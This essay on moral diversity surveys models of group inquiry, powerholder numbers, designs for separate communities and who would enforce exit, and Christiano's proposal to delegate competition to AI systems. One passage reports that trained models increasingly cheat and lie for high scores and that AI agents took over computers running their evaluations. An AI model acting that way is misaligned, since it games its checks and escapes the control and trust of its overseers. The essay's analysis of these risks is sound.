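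Moral inquiry is probably hard in the way that makes links harmful in the model, because evidence is scarce and often misleading. However, billions of people could take part, and the effect shrinks as the number of participants grows. Rosenstock and colleagues were unsure which real communities fall within the narrow range, and concluded only that their results should lower confidence in the effect to some degree. In a preprint of the paper, they had gone further and called cutting links "a robustly poor recommendation".

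They also pointed out other ways to stop a community from settling too early while still letting all its members see all the results. Members could be more stubborn, keep testing options that look worse, or demand more evidence before accepting a conclusion. In every version of the model they discussed, people need to hold different beliefs for a while if the group is to learn well. Separate moral communities could maintain such differences without isolation. A community with its own schools and customs may keep an unpopular view alive for generations while its members read everything that outsiders write against it. The finding therefore gives some support to parallel reflection, but none to restricting contact between communities.

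### Inquiry without an agreed test

All the inquirers in these models receive feedback that moral communities lack. The doctor sees whether her patients recover, and Lazer and Friedman's agents can tell when a neighbour is doing better. Suppose ten isolated communities each have a 70 per cent chance of reaching the right view about animals. At least one of them will almost certainly reach it, but on average three will be wrong, and nobody will know which. Separate inquiry increases the chance that someone finds the answer, but the others benefit only if they can recognise that it is right.

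MacAskill hoped to learn from migration between communities and from convergence in their views. Both are partial substitutes for a test, but either could mislead. People may move to a community because it is richer or less demanding, and communities may agree because they share a bias. For example, if all humans favour their own species, ten human communities could independently reach the same wrong view about animals.

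Some moral disputes depend on ordinary facts, such as whether fish feel pain or how children fare without private families. The models apply fairly directly to these questions, because communities can compare results. The models are much less useful for deciding how much an animal's pain should count against a human's pleasure.

### How much diversity helps?

*The value of moral diversity*, by the research organisation Forethought, contains simple models of how many people should share power over the future if the aim is a nearly ideal outcome. Forethought is concerned that advanced AI could concentrate power in a few hands. The paper calls the people who shape the future "powerholders" and assumes that any two of them differ as much as two people picked at random today. It defines the "correct" values as those the author would endorse on reflection, so readers with other values may measure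 success differently.

One model has three types of powerholder. Bodhisattvas want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse, flourishing beings. Rivals also want vast resources, but for purposes incompatible with the bodhisattvas' aims, such as keeping space untouched. Easygoers care mostly about a good life in and around the Milky Way. When the powerholders divide space by auction, the easygoers bid up the price of nearby galaxies and leave the distant ones to the other two types. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals with equal resources, the future achieves a fraction *B*/(*R* + *B*) of its possible value.

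Suppose a fraction *p* of people are bodhisattvas and a fraction *q* are rivals. If a future with neither type is worth nothing, the expected value with *N* powerholders is *p*/(*p* + *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*]. With very few powerholders, there will probably be no bodhisattva among them, and each additional person is another chance to include one. Once there are plenty of both types, adding more people barely changes the expected value.

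Forethought then adds destroyers, who would ruin everything if they could, for instance by setting off a catastrophe that spreads through the universe. A single destroyer reduces the value to zero. The table shows the results when one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, first without destroyers and then with one destroyer per 100,000 people.

| Powerholders | Expected value, no destroyers | Expected value, with destroyers |
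|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | almost 0% |

If one person in 100,000 is a destroyer, the best number of powerholders is about 15,000. But the rates are guesses. Forethought estimates that between 0.1 and 50 per cent of people are committed enough to doing good, that 10 to 50 per cent of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1 to 100 per cent of those start from the right intuitions. Multiplying these figures gives anything from one bodhisattva in four people to one in a million. If bodhisattvas and rivals are each one in 100 and the destroyer rate stays the same, the best number of powerholders falls to about 380. If they are each one in a million and destroyers are one in 100 million, it rises to about 2.7 million.

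A larger group can also make it worthwhile to fund goods that everyone values a little. Suppose that each person values a unit spent on her private project at 1 and a unit spent on a shared good at *m*. If all *N* people agree to contribute one unit each, each gives up 1 and receives *mN*, so the deal is worthwhile only when *N* is at least 1/*m*. If *m* is 0.001, that takes a thousand people. Forethought guesses that *m* is between one in a million and 1, so adding people would keep helping up to about a million.

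Forethought's estimates for the quality of reflection are lower. A lone ruler may hear only from flatterers, and most of the benefit of having equals who disagree comes from the first ten to a hundred powerholders. Rare moral insights may also need someone with resources to develop them. Forethought guesses that between one in ten and one in 10,000 powerholders would direct AI systems to search every known value system for such insights. Adding powerholders would then improve reflection until there were about 10,000 of them.

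Forethought estimates from the models together that the best number of powerholders is about 10^4 to 10^6. It gives the destroyer model less weight because it doubts that one actor could ruin so much. It also warns that the result is very sensitive to guessed numbers, and that the members of a small group that seized power would probably be much more alike than people picked at random. The models leave out fairness and the illegitimate ways people concentrate power, and Forethought thinks the true optimum is probably higher than this range. The calculations are therefore better evidence against rule by a handful of people than for any particular number.

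If ten billion people lived in 10,000 to a million communities, each would have between 10,000 and a million members. These communities would match Forethought's range for powerholders only if each acted as a unit and differed from the others as much as two random people do. If members kept their own shares of power, there would be ten billion powerholders however many communities they lived in. The benefit from disagreement also requires powerholders to mix with one another instead of withdrawing into the company of friends and AI systems that flatter them. Communities that closed themselves off would lose much of this benefit, even if there were a million of them.

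## Institutional designs and who enforces them

Nobody in the models of sorting raids a neighbour or locks the gate, but any real system of separate communities leaves at least six tasks to somebody:

- stopping one community from attacking another
- enforcing exit, which may mean freeing people from a community that wants to keep them
- informing children about other ways of life
- settling harms that cross borders, such as pollution
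- providing room for new communities
- restraining a community that could destroy all the others

These tasks require very different amounts of power. A force that patrols the border between livestock farmers and militants who want to free the animals never has to enter either community. But informing the children requires access to every school, and restraining a potential destroyer requires knowing what every laboratory is doing. Most proposed designs leave some of these tasks unassigned.

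### Little or no central authority

In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas described one of the most limited common authorities. He pictured a free society as islands in a sea of mutual toleration, where each island is a community with its own authorities. People may join a community on any terms and leave when they no longer accept those terms. The state keeps the peace among the communities, but it doesn't try to make them just or to give their children an education that prepares them to leave. Kukathas accepted that some communities would treat their members badly, partly because he thought a power able to correct all of them would be more dangerous. Under his design, the fifteen-year-old who comes to believe that slaughter is murder is free to leave the livestock farmers, but nobody has a duty to tell her about other communities or to pay for her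 journey.

In *Patchwork*, Curtis Yarvin (2008), a programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug, proposed replacing existing governments with tens or even hundreds of thousands of small sovereign states, each belonging to a joint-stock corporation. The states would have no common authority over them, and deterrence would keep them from attacking one another. Each state's shareholders would appoint a chief executive with total power over its territory, and a majority of them could dismiss him at any time. Residents would be free to move away but would have no vote.

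In the text that Cave Complex reprinted in *Patchwork, A Reader*, Yarvin acknowledged that residents have no means of enforcing their contract, which will probably let them leave with their property for any state that will take them. He relied instead on the profit motive, arguing that a state that locks its residents in will lose its tourists and immigrants, and its captive workers will do as little as they can, so its land will lose value. He compared South Korea with North Korea, which was the more industrial of the two before the war and is now far poorer.

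North Korea is an awkward example for him, because its rulers have kept it closed for decades despite the cost. Profit can also favour closing the border. Suppose a state collects 10 a year from each of 1,000 residents, and 600 of them decide to leave. With open borders, its revenue falls to 4,000. If it closes them and its resentful residents produce half as much, it still collects 5,000. If only 100 people want to leave, it collects 9,000 with open borders and 5,000 with closed ones. So the profit motive best protects the right to leave where few people want to use it. New immigrants could replace the lost revenue, but a state that most of its residents want to leave is unlikely to attract many.

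A state does not gain by admitting people who cost more than they bring in. Yarvin imagined a corporation that owns San Francisco and sells the slums, displacing their residents, who may then move to any state that accepts them. He saw that perhaps none would, and called this an existential challenge to the design. Carson, an anarchist critic, objects that people without capital gain only the freedom to choose which lord will rule them. Smith and Burrows (2021) make a similar point in *Software, Sovereignty and the Post-Neoliberal Politics of Exit*, describing residents who can influence their government only as consumers.

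### A central government with a short list of duties

The blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, imagined a wizard who reveals a chain of unsettled islands and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians start a community without sexual permissiveness, and people who want to lose weight start one where nobody leaves open boxes of doughnuts at work. Alexander began with such cases because he thought individual liberty couldn't handle them. A cigarette billboard forces nobody to smoke, but more people will smoke where there are billboards, and anyone who wants to live without them needs neighbours who agree.

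The wizard then sets up a united government, UniGov. Every community contributes to its army, which crushes anyone who invades another community. UniGov also stops communities from harming one another indirectly, for instance through carbon emissions. No community may broadcast material to another that doesn't want it, and each decides how much outside information to let in.

Alexander gave most attention to children. If a daughter of the conservative Christians is an atheist and a lesbian, she can go to a UniGov embassy, ask for a free ticket, and fly to another community the next day. If her community tries to stop her or threatens her family, UniGov destroys it. Because a child may not know that she can leave, or may believe that leaving is a betrayal, UniGov also regulates child-rearing and teaches a class in every community. Pupils learn what the other communities are like and where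 to find the nearest UniGov representative. They also learn that the capital admits anyone, and that UniGov will provide a ship if they can gather enough people to found a new community.

This design does the most to make the right of exit effective, but Alexander doubted that many people would use it. Americans can move among fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, and he saw little sign that they move for political reasons. Property, jobs, friends and family keep them where they are. He also noted that the real world has no large unsettled frontier, and concluded that the Archipelago was a standard for comparison rather than a practical plan.

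### A guard on every spacecraft

Space would provide the frontier, but it would also put communities out of reach of any central army. If one civilisation conquers a galaxy, its neighbours may not find out for millions of years. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (Forethought, 2026) addresses this problem. It first supposes that space is defence-dominant, meaning that holding a star system takes far fewer resources than seizing it. Each system could then govern itself without much fear of conquest. But nobody outside could stop it from creating suffering on an astronomical scale, wasting resources in a race to claim more of space, or perhaps destroying everyone else.

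The last of these dangers, vacuum decay, depends on physics that nobody yet understands. It is a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path, and a reckless civilisation might be able to trigger it. Forethought cites an estimate by Damon Binder of about 25 per cent that a technologically mature civilisation could do this deliberately. If it is possible, even a tiny risk per system is too much. If there are a billion galaxies with a million inhabited star systems each, and each system has a one in a trillion chance of going rogue, the expected number of rogue systems is 10^15 × 10^−12, or 1,000, and one may be enough to destroy the rest.

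Punishing violations after the fact would be useless, so Forethought wants a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, aboard every spacecraft that leaves the solar system to found a colony. The nightwatchman would remain strong enough to overrule everyone in the colony. It would monitor heavy industry and the creation of new AI systems, block forbidden activities, and prevent further probes from leaving without a copy of itself. Colonists could also ask it to enforce contracts with distant systems, and it might collect taxes for shared projects. The colony would govern itself in everything else. The idea comes partly from a space governance supplement to *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project.

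The code that Forethought sketches protects property and forbids destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering, but it doesn't include a right of exit. A colony could imprison a few thousand dissenters without breaking the code, and the nightwatchman, which decides which ships may leave, would have no duty to let them board. People could add a right of exit and enforce it with the machinery already in place. But the nightwatchman would then have to watch families and prisons as well as factories, and Forethought hopes to keep surveillance away from individuals.

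### A federation that contains expansionist cultures

Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, worries less about armies than about cultures that spread until no others remain. The article describes a world of many communities by two variables. Cultural integrity is how well a community passes on its way of life to children and newcomers, and permeability is how easily people and ideas cross its borders. Combining high and low values of each gives four possible futures:

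| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| **High integrity** | Enclosure: each community keeps its values, and nobody can leave | Meta-utopia: communities stay distinct while people and ideas move between them |
| **Low integrity** | Collapse: cultures lose their character, and nothing from outside can revive them | Takeover: one culture replaces all the others |

Ramsahoye prefers communities with high integrity and open borders, and would have a democratic world federation maintain them. The federation would protect freedom to leave and to enter, and it would need some way for dissatisfied groups to start new communities. His nearest existing example is charter cities, which are new cities with their own laws. AI representatives of each culture would negotiate in a kind of parliament. The federation would also restrain cultures that seek to impose their values everywhere.

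Containment works only if communities can resist unwanted influence more easily than others can exert it. If they can't, Ramsahoye writes, the federation must exclude expansionist cultures or perhaps eliminate them. He also allows non-violent intervention to dismantle a community that suppresses its members' rights. This is hard to reconcile with his wish for a transition that rests on voluntary cooperation. The word "expansionist" is also vague. It could cover both a missionary religion that makes converts by argument and a movement against slavery, since members of both want their views to spread everywhere. Whoever decides which of them is a threat will have great power over what people may come to believe.

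The table compares who would perform each task under the five designs.

| Task | Kukathas | Patchwork | Archipelago | Nightwatchman | Ramsahoye's federation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping attacks | Thin common authority | Deterrence | UniGov's army | AI guard in each star system | Federation and defensive technology |
| Enforcing exit | Freedom to leave, without help | Profit motive | Embassies, free tickets and the army | Not in the code | Legal right and intervention |
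| Informing children | Nobody | Nobody | UniGov's classes | Nobody | Nobody in particular |
| Settling cross-border harms | Communities themselves | States themselves | UniGov | AI guard, for the gravest harms | AI representatives |
| Providing room | Nobody | Nobody | Free ships to empty islands | New star systems, each under guard | A mechanism yet to be designed |
| Restraining a destroyer | Nobody | Deterrence | UniGov's army | AI guard, in advance | Containment or exclusion |

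### Why nobody can leave the enforcer

Suppose UniGov learns that a community is holding a woman who wants to leave. It can free her only if it can overpower the community. If communities had a right to withdraw from the Archipelago, this one could withdraw when the soldiers arrived and keep her. To protect each person's right to leave a community, UniGov must therefore deny communities the right to leave the Archipelago.

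Enforcing a right to leave every community requires a power that nobody can leave. A group whose members all agree to withdraw from UniGov might claim an exception, but within twenty years it will have children who never agreed. Either UniGov still protects those children, and the group hasn't really left, or they have no enforceable right of exit. Individuals can move from any island to any other, but they can't move beyond UniGov's reach either, because somebody could build a prison there.

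Patchwork has no central enforcer like UniGov, so nobody enforces the right to leave. Kukathas's design falls somewhere between the two, depending on what its common authority does when a community refuses to let a member go. If the authority sends in police, it is a small UniGov. If it doesn't, members can leave only when their community allows it.

The conclusion doesn't rule out separate communities. People in ordinary states can't opt out of the courts either, and many of them live freely. The enforcer also only has to be stronger than any single community that takes captives, not stronger than all the communities together. If a hundred communities could each raise 1,000 soldiers, an army of 5,000 could defeat any one of them but would lose to all of them at once. The enforcer is a limited guardian rather than a ruler only if that balance can last.

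### Can the power stay narrow?

One reply is to give the enforcer few duties. Alexander claimed that UniGov does very little, but he gives it more duties as his essay goes on. It starts by banning war, then limits emissions, controls what communities may broadcast to one another, regulates child-rearing, teaches every child and runs a capital city. It also taxes people who move away after a high-tax community has educated their children. In a later passage about racial separatism, Alexander would also have it redistribute money from rich communities to poor ones. Each new duty solves a problem that the earlier rules left open, and a real government would face many more of these problems.

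*Cyber-Libertarian Exit* (2025), a draft paper by two law professors, describes how online communities above a moderate size similarly tend to develop a bureaucracy for moderating content. The comparison is loose, since moderators can't use physical force and users can close their accounts. But if bureaucracy grows where leaving is that easy, it will probably grow at least as much where nobody can leave.

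A constitution could limit UniGov to a written list of powers that only a large majority of communities may extend. That would slow its growth but leave it without the power to address dangers its founders didn't foresee. If the founders hadn't known about global warming, for example, a few communities that profit from coal could block any rule on emissions.

Yarvin thought that such limits were an illusion. He argued that a government cannot bind itself, and that if a court decides what the government may do, the court is the real sovereign. He was right that a written rule does not enforce itself, but he overlooked the difference between one person with final authority and several bodies that need one another. If judges have no soldiers and officers can't lawfully act without a judge's order, they have to collude to abuse their power. Collusion is possible, but it is harder than a decision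 by a single chief executive, whom Yarvin calls the Delegate.

Capture is a separate danger even if UniGov has few duties, because one of them is commanding an army. The forum post *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex* asks who would serve in that army, who would control it, and who would choose the teachers and write the curriculum. It also complains that the islanders pay taxes to a government in which they have no say. Readers replied that Alexander had offered a model for thinking about small changes, not a constitution. This is a fair defence of the essay, but anyone building the Archipelago would still have to answer the questions. If the communities elect UniGov's officials in proportion to their population, the largest will control it. If each community has one vote, a faction could multiply its votes by splitting into many small communities.

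An enforcer with narrow power can also be too weak. In the example of a hundred communities, suppose one grows until it can raise 200,000 soldiers while the others stay at 1,000 each. UniGov's 5,000 soldiers could no longer free anyone from that community. An army large enough to do so would outnumber the other communities' combined 99,000 soldiers, and they could no longer resist it. The enforcer can stay limited only while the communities remain roughly equal, so its safety depends partly on how fast they grow.

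### Can the communities enforce exit themselves?

If no central enforcer is safe, the communities might restrain one another. Yarvin observed that civilisation had flourished in politically divided places, such as ancient Greece and medieval Italy, but he admitted that systems of many independent powers have a poor record of stability. A patchwork can merge into one state or be dominated by its strongest member, and either would create a central enforcer. It can also split into two alliances that fight for control of the world, and so over which of them becomes the enforcer.

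A balance of power is better at stopping attacks than at enforcing the right to leave. If one community conquers its neighbour, the others may be next, so they have reason to resist. But a community that imprisons its own members threatens nobody else. Suppose that freeing the prisoners would take 50 units of resources, and that each of ninety-nine other communities would give up to 1 unit to see them freed. Together they would give up to 99, but none would give 50 alone, and each would rather let the others contribute. A treaty could divide the burden at about 0.5 units each. The communities would then need some way to punish those that refuse to contribute, which would be the beginning of a central authority.

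Rules against interference can keep the peace between communities, but they can also protect a community that won't let its members leave. Ramsahoye traces the idea of non-interference to the Peace of Westphalia of 1648 and notes that the United Nations Charter still reflects it. If a community may not invade its neighbour to close the farms, it also may not invade to free a farmer's daughter who wants to leave. He would make exit an exception to non-interference, but an aggressor could then claim to be rescuing captives. He also wants an arrangement that every community does best to uphold, so that none would gain by closing its borders or expanding. That would remove most of the need for a guardian, but he doesn't show which rules or technologies would achieve it.

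In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful about dispersed authority. They reject the assumption that reasonable people with enough time and information would agree on one morality. They see society as a patchwork of communities that keep disagreeing, held together by courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise. People may obey a rule they dislike because they accept the procedure behind it, because they benefit from the system, or because everyone has always obeyed.

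If these motives are common, an enforcer can be small because it seldom has to use force. But Leibo and colleagues also list coercion among the things that hold society together, and their example is the federal enforcement of school desegregation in the United States after *Brown v. Board of Education*. Local authorities had defied the Supreme Court, and other states could not make them obey. Dispersed authority handled most disagreements there, but the central government stepped in when a local majority refused to respect a minority's rights. The right to leave a community will often need enforcing against a local majority too.

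### Can machines do the enforcing?

The remaining reply is to build the limits into technology. In Patchwork, every weapon has a cryptographic lock. Shareholders hold parts of a secret key, and a majority can withdraw the chief executive's authority. Weapons held by disloyal forces then stop working, so any unit that stays loyal can defeat the rest. In a comment thread at Econlib (2009), a reader objected that soldiers might side with a popular revolt, or that generals might fight over the state's revenues. Yarvin answered that a cryptographic chain of command makes loyalty unnecessary.

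The weapon locks remove a protection for residents. Rulers have sometimes fallen because soldiers refused to fire on a crowd, but with locked weapons such a refusal is useless if another unit or a machine will obey. Although the locks protect the shareholders from their employees, the design gives residents no protection from the shareholders. Yarvin also acknowledged that it might take a day to authorise a new Delegate and another day or two to capture the old one. A Delegate who expected dismissal could use that time, or the months before it, to find the people who hold the key.

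The nightwatchman has no shareholders, and Forethought hopes that engineers will eventually be able to prove that it enforces its code and does nothing else. Forethought says it would probably oppose the proposal without strong guarantees of this kind. But a proof can only show that a system follows its specification. It can't settle what counts as astronomical suffering, a moral question that two communities will answer differently if they disagree about animals. Someone who thinks insects suffer, for example, might find astronomical suffering on any planet with a large biosphere.

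The risks of growth and capture also depend on who may change the code. Forethought suggests that everyone could vote on new prohibitions, which every nightwatchman would then enforce. If most voters came to regard meat as murder, they could close every livestock farm in every star system, and the farmers would have nowhere to go. A code that nobody can change would prevent this, but it would also lock in the founders' mistakes. Forethought recognises this dilemma and would postpone both the choice and the first interstellar probes until people have reflected enough. That delay would itself be a long reflection, and somebody would have to enforce a ban on leaving the solar system while it lasted.

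The risk of technical failure makes it hard to choose between one nightwatchman design and many. With 10^15 star systems, keeping the expected number of failures at 0.01 requires each nightwatchman to have a failure probability of no more than 10^−17. Identical copies would share any bug, so their failures would not be independent. Suppose any single design has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fatal flaw. With one design everywhere, there is a 1 per cent chance that every guard is flawed. With fifty independent designs, it is practically impossible that all of them are flawed, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent. Many designs are safer if the main danger is that the guards turn on the colonies, but one design is safer if a single unguarded colony can destroy everything. Forethought notes the trade-off but doesn't settle it.

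Forethought also suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe has carried galaxies so far apart that nothing in one can affect another. Destruction in one galaxy could no longer spread to others, but nobody would be left to prevent extreme suffering. People would also have fewer places to go, because they could move only within their own galaxy, and they could not leave a regime that ruled all of it.

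### Barriers that also shut members in

Even a perfect guard against violence wouldn't stop one culture from absorbing the rest by persuasion. Ramsahoye imagines propaganda that AI systems tailor to each person's weaknesses, and slow nudging that people mistake for their own thinking. A community that feared this could close its borders and filter what its members see. But the barriers that keep out a hostile culture also trap members, silence dissenters and cut people off from moral ideas they might have learned from, and removing the barriers lets the hostile culture in. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one part of Ramsahoye's article, calls this the symmetry problem.

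If one community develops more persuasive messages, its neighbours need stronger filters to keep their way of life, and the community with the weakest filter loses its members first. After several rounds, only closed communities may remain, even if no community intended this. Each could still grant its members a formal right to leave, but hardly anyone would know of a place to go. Ramsahoye adds that a state might eventually be able to create people who are certain to share its values, which Nozick's thought experiment forbids. An authority that only enforces the right to leave would have no cases to act on, because nobody would ask to leave.

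Aggarwal thinks communities can be both open and distinct only if their defences can be selective, and he treats whether defences can be selective as an open empirical question. A selective filter would block manipulation and let arguments through, so somebody has to tell the two apart. Community leaders have a motive to call every outside argument manipulation. An outside body that made the decision would control what everybody hears. Each adult could instead choose her own filter, but then the community couldn't keep out things that people had joined it to escape, such as cigarette billboards.

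In Alexander's Archipelago, communities may shut out whatever information they like, but every child must attend UniGov's class. This is probably the most practical of the compromises, because it guarantees children some knowledge without making communities admit all information. It may still be too weak, because a weekly lesson would compete with parents, friends and everything else the child hears, and an adult who begins to doubt at forty would have to rely on what she remembers from the class.

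Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to fit the norms of the setting they work in, because a system that has learned only one society's manners will seem rude or hostile in another. They propose that communities customise their systems, that the systems keep adapting, and that many centres of authority govern them. This would make it harder for a single company or government to spread its values through everyone's assistant, so one culture would be less likely to take over.

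But the same customisation could make a community more closed. Suppose the livestock farmers' daughter has an AI tutor that follows her community's norms. If she asks how people live elsewhere, it may change the subject, as her teachers would. The common rules could require every tutor to answer that question truthfully. Somebody would then have to inspect the tutors in every community and have the power to replace any that don't.

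## Deliberating apart while AI systems compete

Even if an army protects a community from attack, the community can lose influence to neighbours who grow richer while it deliberates. Suppose the vegans, a community that has given up all use of animals, spend a century debating what to do about wild animals while the livestock farmers build factories. The farmers may end up owning so much that the vegans' conclusions hardly matter. In 2021 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people want), proposed "decoupling", in which people hand the competition over to AI systems and deliberate separately from it. Each group would have its own protectors, so the proposal seems to need no guardian.

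### Delegating the competition

Christiano used "deliberation" to mean thinking about what we want, learning about the world, talking to one another and settling disagreements. Competition, in his sense, included activities such as making money, running political campaigns, advertising and fighting wars. It favours ideas that spread easily and people who can win a fight. He feared that AI would make competition faster and more complicated, and so derail deliberation.

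Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about how to use the future. They could pause the competition until they have worked out what they want, but they would have to stop economic development as well as fighting, because a factory Bob builds today could give him an advantage later. Christiano didn't reject a pause, but he thought it was uncertain and a long way off, so people would need something else in the meantime.

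Under decoupling, the competition continues. Alice gives an AI system control of her resources and tells it to keep her safe and gather flexible influence, meaning money, energy and other things she could use for almost any purpose. She deliberates at her own pace while the system shields her from the competition. When she has a clearer idea of what she wants, she tells the system how to use what it has gathered. She doesn't need to know at the start whether she will want wildlife sanctuaries or farms, since both need land and energy. Without AI, people can only compete first and deliberate afterwards, or leave the deliberating to their descendants, and by then years of competition will have changed them.

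The proposal assumes that the AI systems are aligned. If Alice's system seeks influence for its own purposes, she has created another competitor and given it everything she owns. One reader of the proposal pointed out that even an obedient system may run into trouble, because Alice's intentions may not be well defined in a strange situation. Suppose the system could double her wealth by secretly funding a political movement in Bob's community. Whether she would approve is a moral question she has put off answering. The system has to guess or interrupt her, and this will happen more often as the competition becomes more complicated.

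Alignment is still far from assured. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that nobody can yet rely on any of the proposed remedies. He also discusses OpenAI tests in which AI agents took over the computers running their evaluation. He now thinks developers should probably slow down. His reason is safety rather than moral reflection, but his argument suggests that decoupling may itself have to wait for a partial pause.

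Alice's system must also be about as capable as Bob's. Christiano relates his proposal to what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly that an aligned system can gain influence as fast as its rivals by copying whatever works for them. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal wealth, and hers grows by 4 per cent a year while his grows by 5. After fifty years she owns 38 per cent of their combined wealth, and after 200 years only 13 per cent. If the vegans forbid their system to use a profitable but dishonest strategy, they lose influence because of their values, which decoupling was meant to prevent.

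Equally good systems can still have unequal luck, so Alice and Bob may still be talking when it becomes clear that one of them will be far more powerful. Suppose each values a share *s* of the world's resources at √*s* and has an even chance of winning everything. The gamble is worth 0.5 to each, while an equal split is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, so both would agree in advance to split. Once Bob has won, splitting would reduce the value of his share from 1 to about 0.71, so he has no selfish reason to accept it.

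Christiano calls his own suggestions for this problem weird. Alice and Bob could quickly agree to isolate themselves from news of the competition until they reach a fuller agreement. They could also agree that someone will divide the resources long after the competition ends, based on a prediction of what they would have decided if they had never learned the result. Or the winner could simulate the loser as a winner, so carefully that neither can tell which of them is in the simulation. The first two ideas work only if something makes the winner keep the agreement, and the third works only if the winner already wants to be fair.

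### Why the groups might have to separate

Persuasion is part of both deliberation and competition. Alice learns from Bob by talking to him, because he has had experiences that she hasn't and may notice her mistakes. But talking also lets him manipulate her, for example by choosing which facts to mention or by exploiting her fears. Suppose the vegans send the farmers a film about slaughterhouses. It might show the farmers something they have avoided thinking about, or it might show the worst slaughterhouse in the country, edited by an AI system to target each viewer's weaknesses, or it might do both.

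If Alice expects manipulation, she also has a reason to become smarter faster than Bob, which may lead her to rely on AI systems before she trusts them. Christiano suggested that people could agree not to race ahead or to use certain kinds of manipulation. They might have to agree early, before they suspect one another of trying to manipulate the agreement itself. Otherwise they could split up and deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time. They could still trade and cooperate but not really learn from each other. He did not think this was a clean solution, and he doubted that anyone could fully separate deliberation from competition.

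Unlike liberty and discovery, this reason for parallel reflection clearly favours restricting contact. Rosenstock and colleagues found little benefit in cutting links between inquirers, but the inquirers in their model always report their results honestly. Cutting links makes more sense if a colleague may be lying. The right of exit then becomes harder to protect. A farmer who asks to join the vegans may be a sincere convert, or her old community may have sent her to change the vegans' minds. If the vegans can't tell, they have a reason to turn her away, and so does every other community.

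Separation is also hard to reverse. After a century apart, Alice doesn't know whether Bob's community wants to share what it has learned or has decided to deceive her. Christiano thought that if either side had turned hostile, they might find it very hard to negotiate in good faith until technology had matured. He suggested that the groups might share details of their histories, so that each could see how the other had reached its views. But a hostile group could leave out its decision to deceive, or add material designed to influence the reader.

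He also suggested that Alice and Bob might each join a new community, created for this purpose, whose origin they trust. For instance, fifty farmers and fifty vegans might move to an island and use only AI systems that both sides have inspected. This might work for the hundred islanders, but when they return with a joint conclusion, their old neighbours will have to decide whether they reached it by argument or were manipulated into it.

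Christiano expected automated systems to read most messages before people do and to warn recipients of the sender's likely purpose. The writer Wei Dai, who had discussed these problems with him for years, imagined an AI system warning someone that his message would lead the recipient's AI to flag him as possibly under hostile influence, and might get him blocked. Dai worried that people would then say what the filters predicted they would say, and that moral progress would depend more on the filters' models of people than on anyone's thinking. If the models were bad, people might no longer be able to work together to improve them.

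An example shows how mistrust can get worse. Suppose the vegans send the farmers 1,000 messages that could change their minds, 900 honest and 100 manipulative. The farmers' filter blocks 95 per cent of the manipulative messages and 20 per cent of the honest ones, so 720 honest messages and 5 manipulative ones get through. If instead 100 of the messages are honest and 900 are manipulative, 80 honest messages and 45 manipulative ones get through. Over a third of the messages the farmers receive are now manipulative, so they have good reason to tighten the filter, even though doing so will block more honest messages too.

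The farmers could instead let everything in and give it less weight. In simulations based on Zollman's model, *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) found that inquirers who discounted their neighbours' evidence took longer to reach the truth. Suppose the farmers think the odds are 1 to 16 that fish feel pain, and each report from the vegans ought to multiply those odds by 4. Two reports would make the odds even. If the farmers discount each report so that it only doubles the odds, they need four. The delay is tolerable when reports keep arriving and the farmers can eventually check them. On a purely moral question, they may have nothing to check, and they could keep discounting a good argument forever.

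### Would isolated groups correct their mistakes?

Competition also does some good, and the prospect of losing it frightened Christiano, although he favoured decoupling on balance. He gave three examples, with Alice and Bob in new roles. Alice doesn't care what happens to her resources and never wants to think about it. Bob's community has such bad habits of reasoning that it gets ordinary facts wrong and reaches insane conclusions about what to do. Charlie is careless, and if he deliberates for long enough he will build a misaligned AI system or drive himself mad. A yearly risk of one in 1,000 would give a 63 per cent chance of this happening within 1,000 years.

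All three would normally lose influence to people who are more careful or more interested in the future, but under ideal decoupling they keep what they have. If they and a careful fourth person, Dana, each start with a quarter of the resources, three quarters may go to projects that nobody would want on reflection. If the four compete instead, and Dana's wealth grows 2 per cent a year faster than the others', she will hold about 71 per cent after a century. But the result would be the same if Dana were ruthless instead of careful, because competition corrects mistakes only when they make people less able to win.

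Dai thought competition might have done much more than remove a few careless people. He suggested that modern standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to catch up in living standards. Without such pressure, ideas about good reasoning might drift at random, as clothing fashions do, because people express beliefs partly to show which group they belong to. New technology could also disrupt these standards, and he thought cable news and social media already had.

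Christiano replied that he and Dai disagreed about how common such failures are. Competition usefully weeds out people who go wrong when they are few, but progress may depend on it if almost everyone goes wrong. At the extreme, groups would have to keep splitting so that selection could continue among them. This would be a harsher version of Nozick's filter, because communities would lose when others outgrew or defeated them rather than when their members left.

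He saw little evidence that permanent decline is common. He considered whether communist China changed course only because it had failed to solve basic material problems, in which case a society with secure wealth might never change, but he wasn't persuaded. He also noted that violence and insecure property rights are essential to many stories of severe decline. Dai answered that he could already see severe decline. In local policy debates, people had begun to weigh arguments by the speaker's race and sex, and several people close to him had become certain that the 2020 American election was stolen. He asked what would make people abandon such ideas.

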